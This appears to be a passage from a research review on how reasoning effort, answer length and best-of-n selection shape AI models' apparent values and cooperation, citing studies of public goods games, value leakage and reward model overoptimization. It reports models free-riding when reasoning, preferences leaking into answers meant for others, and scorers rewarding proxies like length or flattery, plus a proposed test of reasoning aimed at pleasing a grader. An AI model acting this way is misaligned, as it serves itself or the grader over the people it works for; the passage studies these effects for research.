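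*Value Leakage* (2026) measured how much models' own preferences influence answers meant to serve someone else. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were less biased by their preferences at higher reasoning effort, both when choosing activities and in an experiment with bets and donations. If reasoning mainly uncovered preferences, their influence might have grown instead. Perhaps reasoning reminds a model whose interests it is meant to serve. Reasoning also moderated the opinions that Liu and colleagues had trained into their models.

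Other results are less consistent. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) gave models the same 285 prompts at every effort setting and counted how often they put protecting a particular subject ahead of comparing the physical consequences of two actions. Several models did this less often when they thought more, but the effect was not consistent across models. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested seven models with thinking limits of up to 8,192 tokens on estimates, trade-offs and choices between differently framed options. Thinking longer did not reliably reduce any model's cognitive biases.

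A higher effort setting doesn't guarantee more thinking. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026), raising the setting changed how often Claude Opus 5 reasoned visibly but had no detectable effect on its forced choices. Even at maximum effort, it reasoned before only 21.8% of its answers. If reasoning had shifted the choice rate by 20 percentage points in those answers, the overall rate would have moved by only about 4 points, which is easy to miss. Studies of effort therefore need to report how much the model reasoned.

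### Short answers and long ones

Writing a longer answer, as distinct from reasoning for longer, can also change which values a model seems to hold. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (Nair and Wang, 2025) compared shorter and longer answers from five small models with 7 to 9 billion weights, before and after post-training.

For short answers, each model chose between two actions in 1,360 everyday dilemmas, such as whether someone should reveal a health problem. Each action came with a group of values, such as honesty and courage versus privacy and independence. From these choices, the researchers rated 301 values with TrueSkill, a method for rating individual players from the results of team games. For long answers, they had each model write 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with those it valued most, and ranked each value by how early it appeared.

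The rankings from short and long answers were only weakly correlated, and post-training modestly improved the agreement. Rankings from 10 and 20 arguments resembled each other more than either resembled the ranking from 5.

Some of the disagreement must come from the method. A value can come up early in an essay because it is easy to argue for, even if it doesn't often decide what the model would do. Some of the models' long answers also differed a lot when the researchers repeated the same request, which limits how closely a ranking based on them can match any other. The study is good evidence that a one-word answer poorly predicts what a small model will emphasise in an essay, but weaker evidence that the extra length changes what the model prefers.

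### Reasoning and cooperation

The largest effect of reasoning appeared in an economic game. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) gave a model 100 points and told it that it was in a group of four. Each player could keep the points or put them into a pool, which the game doubled and split equally. A player who contributes 100 points gets only 50 of them back, so a player always ends up with more by keeping them. But if everyone contributes, each player ends up with 200 points, compared with 100 if nobody does.

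GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials when it answered directly and 33% when it first wrote 15 steps of reasoning. Most of the drop had happened by five or six steps. Asking the model to reflect on its first answer and choose again had a similar effect.

Li and Shirado then compared models sold with and without built-in reasoning, running each 100 times.

| Models | Contributed without reasoning | Contributed with reasoning |
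|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 96 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 100 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 23 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | 99 | 93 |

Only the Claude comparison switches reasoning on and off in one model, and it shows by far the smallest drop from a high starting point. The other comparisons use different models, and *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) warns that reasoning and non-reasoning models can also differ in their training data, size and safety training. Reasoning did make Claude less generous in another game, where it gave a partner an average of 32 of its 100 points, down from 41 without reasoning.

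Li and Shirado suggest that human feedback taught models to be generous, while reasoning techniques have roots in programs built to beat people at poker, where one player's gain is another's loss. A simpler explanation is that the prompt described a game with points but gave no purpose for them. A model that reasons will work out that keeping points leaves it with more, and may treat earning them as the aim. In one example, the list of reasoning steps GPT-4o wrote ended with ensuring its self-interest.

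Researchers could check this by telling GPT-4o that it will lose 50 points by contributing, whatever the others do, and having it choose without reasoning. If it then kept its points, reasoning had only given the model a fact it lacked. If it still contributed, reasoning had changed how it weighed its own points against other people's.

Groups earned fewer points when every member was a reasoning model. Over ten rounds, groups made up entirely of o1 earned an average of 740 points, while groups of GPT-4o earned 3,932. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by free-riding on their contributions.

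Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models in 38 games and found much smaller differences between thinking and non-thinking versions. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.3% of the time without thinking and 39.8% with it, while Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without thinking and 26.5% with it. These games usually lasted ten rounds, so a model had more reason to build trust than in a single-round game.

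Cooperation varied much more between releases than it did with thinking on or off. It fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8.3% in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% in Gemini 3 Flash. On this evidence, a company worried about how cooperative its AI agents are should pay more attention to which model it buys than to whether thinking is on.

### Choosing the best of many answers

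In *best-of-n* sampling, a model writes n answers, a separate scorer rates them, and a program keeps the highest-rated one. The scorer is often a reward model, so its rating is only a proxy for quality.

Suppose an answer beats a share u of everything the model might write, according to the scorer. Choosing the best of n makes that answer n × uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as before. With n = 4, an answer at the very top becomes four times as likely, and one in the middle (u = 0.5) becomes half as likely. Taking the logarithm of this factor and averaging it over the answers that the program keeps gives the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the original model:

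KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The formula gives 0.64 for n = 4 and 3.17 for n = 64. It assumes that no two answers get the same score, and it doesn't depend on what the scorer rewards. For the same n, a scorer that rewards honesty and one that rewards flattery move the model equally far, but in different directions.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what this selection does to an answer's true quality. Human ratings were too expensive, so a large "gold" reward model stood in for people. The researchers had it compare pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of those comparisons, and used the smaller models as scorers. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

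R = d(α − βd)

where α and β are constants fitted to the data. The term αd is the early benefit of selection, and βd² is the damage, which grows faster. Quality peaks when d = α/2β. The table uses made-up constants, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Answers to choose from | KL | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.99 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 0.66 |

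With these constants, choosing among 60,000 answers is hardly better than choosing among four. The researchers chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger scorers, and scorers trained on more comparisons, gave better results. When a larger model wrote the answers, selection improved them less, but their quality peaked at almost the same KL.

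Random errors in the scorer can't explain the decline. If its rating is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves of equal width, then half of any gain in the rating is a gain in true quality, so selecting higher-rated answers would never make them worse. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those in the scorer's training data. For example, a scorer might learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after the extra length has stopped helping.

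### How much selection a scorer can support

The 2022 study found no neat rule for how the result depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They prove that, in a simplified setting where the quality of answers follows a bell curve with spread σ, the gain from selection is roughly at most

σ √(2 × min{K, ln(pM)})

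Here K is the divergence from the original model, M is the number of comparisons used to train the scorer, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. At first the gain grows with the square root of K, as in the earlier formula. Once K passes ln(pM), the comparisons contain too little information to support any further gain, and stronger selection may do harm.

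More data raises the ceiling slowly. If p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only about 40%. In experiments with a gold model of 70 billion weights, the best gain did rise in proportion to the square root of ln M, apart from a constant. This fitted the results much better than M or its square root did, though a plain logarithm fitted almost as well. The pattern also held when about a third of the preference labels differed from the gold model's own ranking.

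No single value of n is safe. A company that improves its model but keeps an old scorer shouldn't assume it can use a larger n than before. Both studies used another reward model as the gold standard, so neither captures the mistakes people make when judging answers.

### The model's preference or the scorer's

With majority voting over many answers, the model that chooses a kayak over a parrot 61% of the time ends up with the kayak almost every time. If the model instead answers only four times and a scorer that prefers parrots picks the result, the kayak wins only when all four answers choose it, which happens 14% of the time (0.61⁴). The weights and the question are the same in both cases, but the second result reflects the scorer's preference instead of the model's. Anyone who fitted a utility model to the choices of the model and scorer together would conclude that the system prefers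 parrots.

However, the scorer can only choose from what the model writes. If the model chose the kayak 99.9% of the time, the kayak would still win 94% of the time with 64 answers, and 37% with 1,000. A scorer therefore overrides the model in close decisions first, and in firm ones only when n is very large. Developers can tell which choices come from the model by running it with two scorers that favor opposite options and seeing which choices stay the same.

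Longer reasoning can involve similar selection inside the model, since a model may draft several options and reject all but one. More reasoning should make its choices fit its effective values better if it judges the options by the standard it would use anyway, but should make it better at pleasing a grader if it judges them by what it thinks the grader wants. Researchers could test which standard the model uses by repeating Højmark and colleagues' experiment, with two copies that hold opposite beliefs about the grader, and varying how long each copy reasons. If the gap between the copies' choices widened with longer reasoning, even when both had recalled what the grader prefers, that would mean the extra reasoning was going into satisfying the grader.
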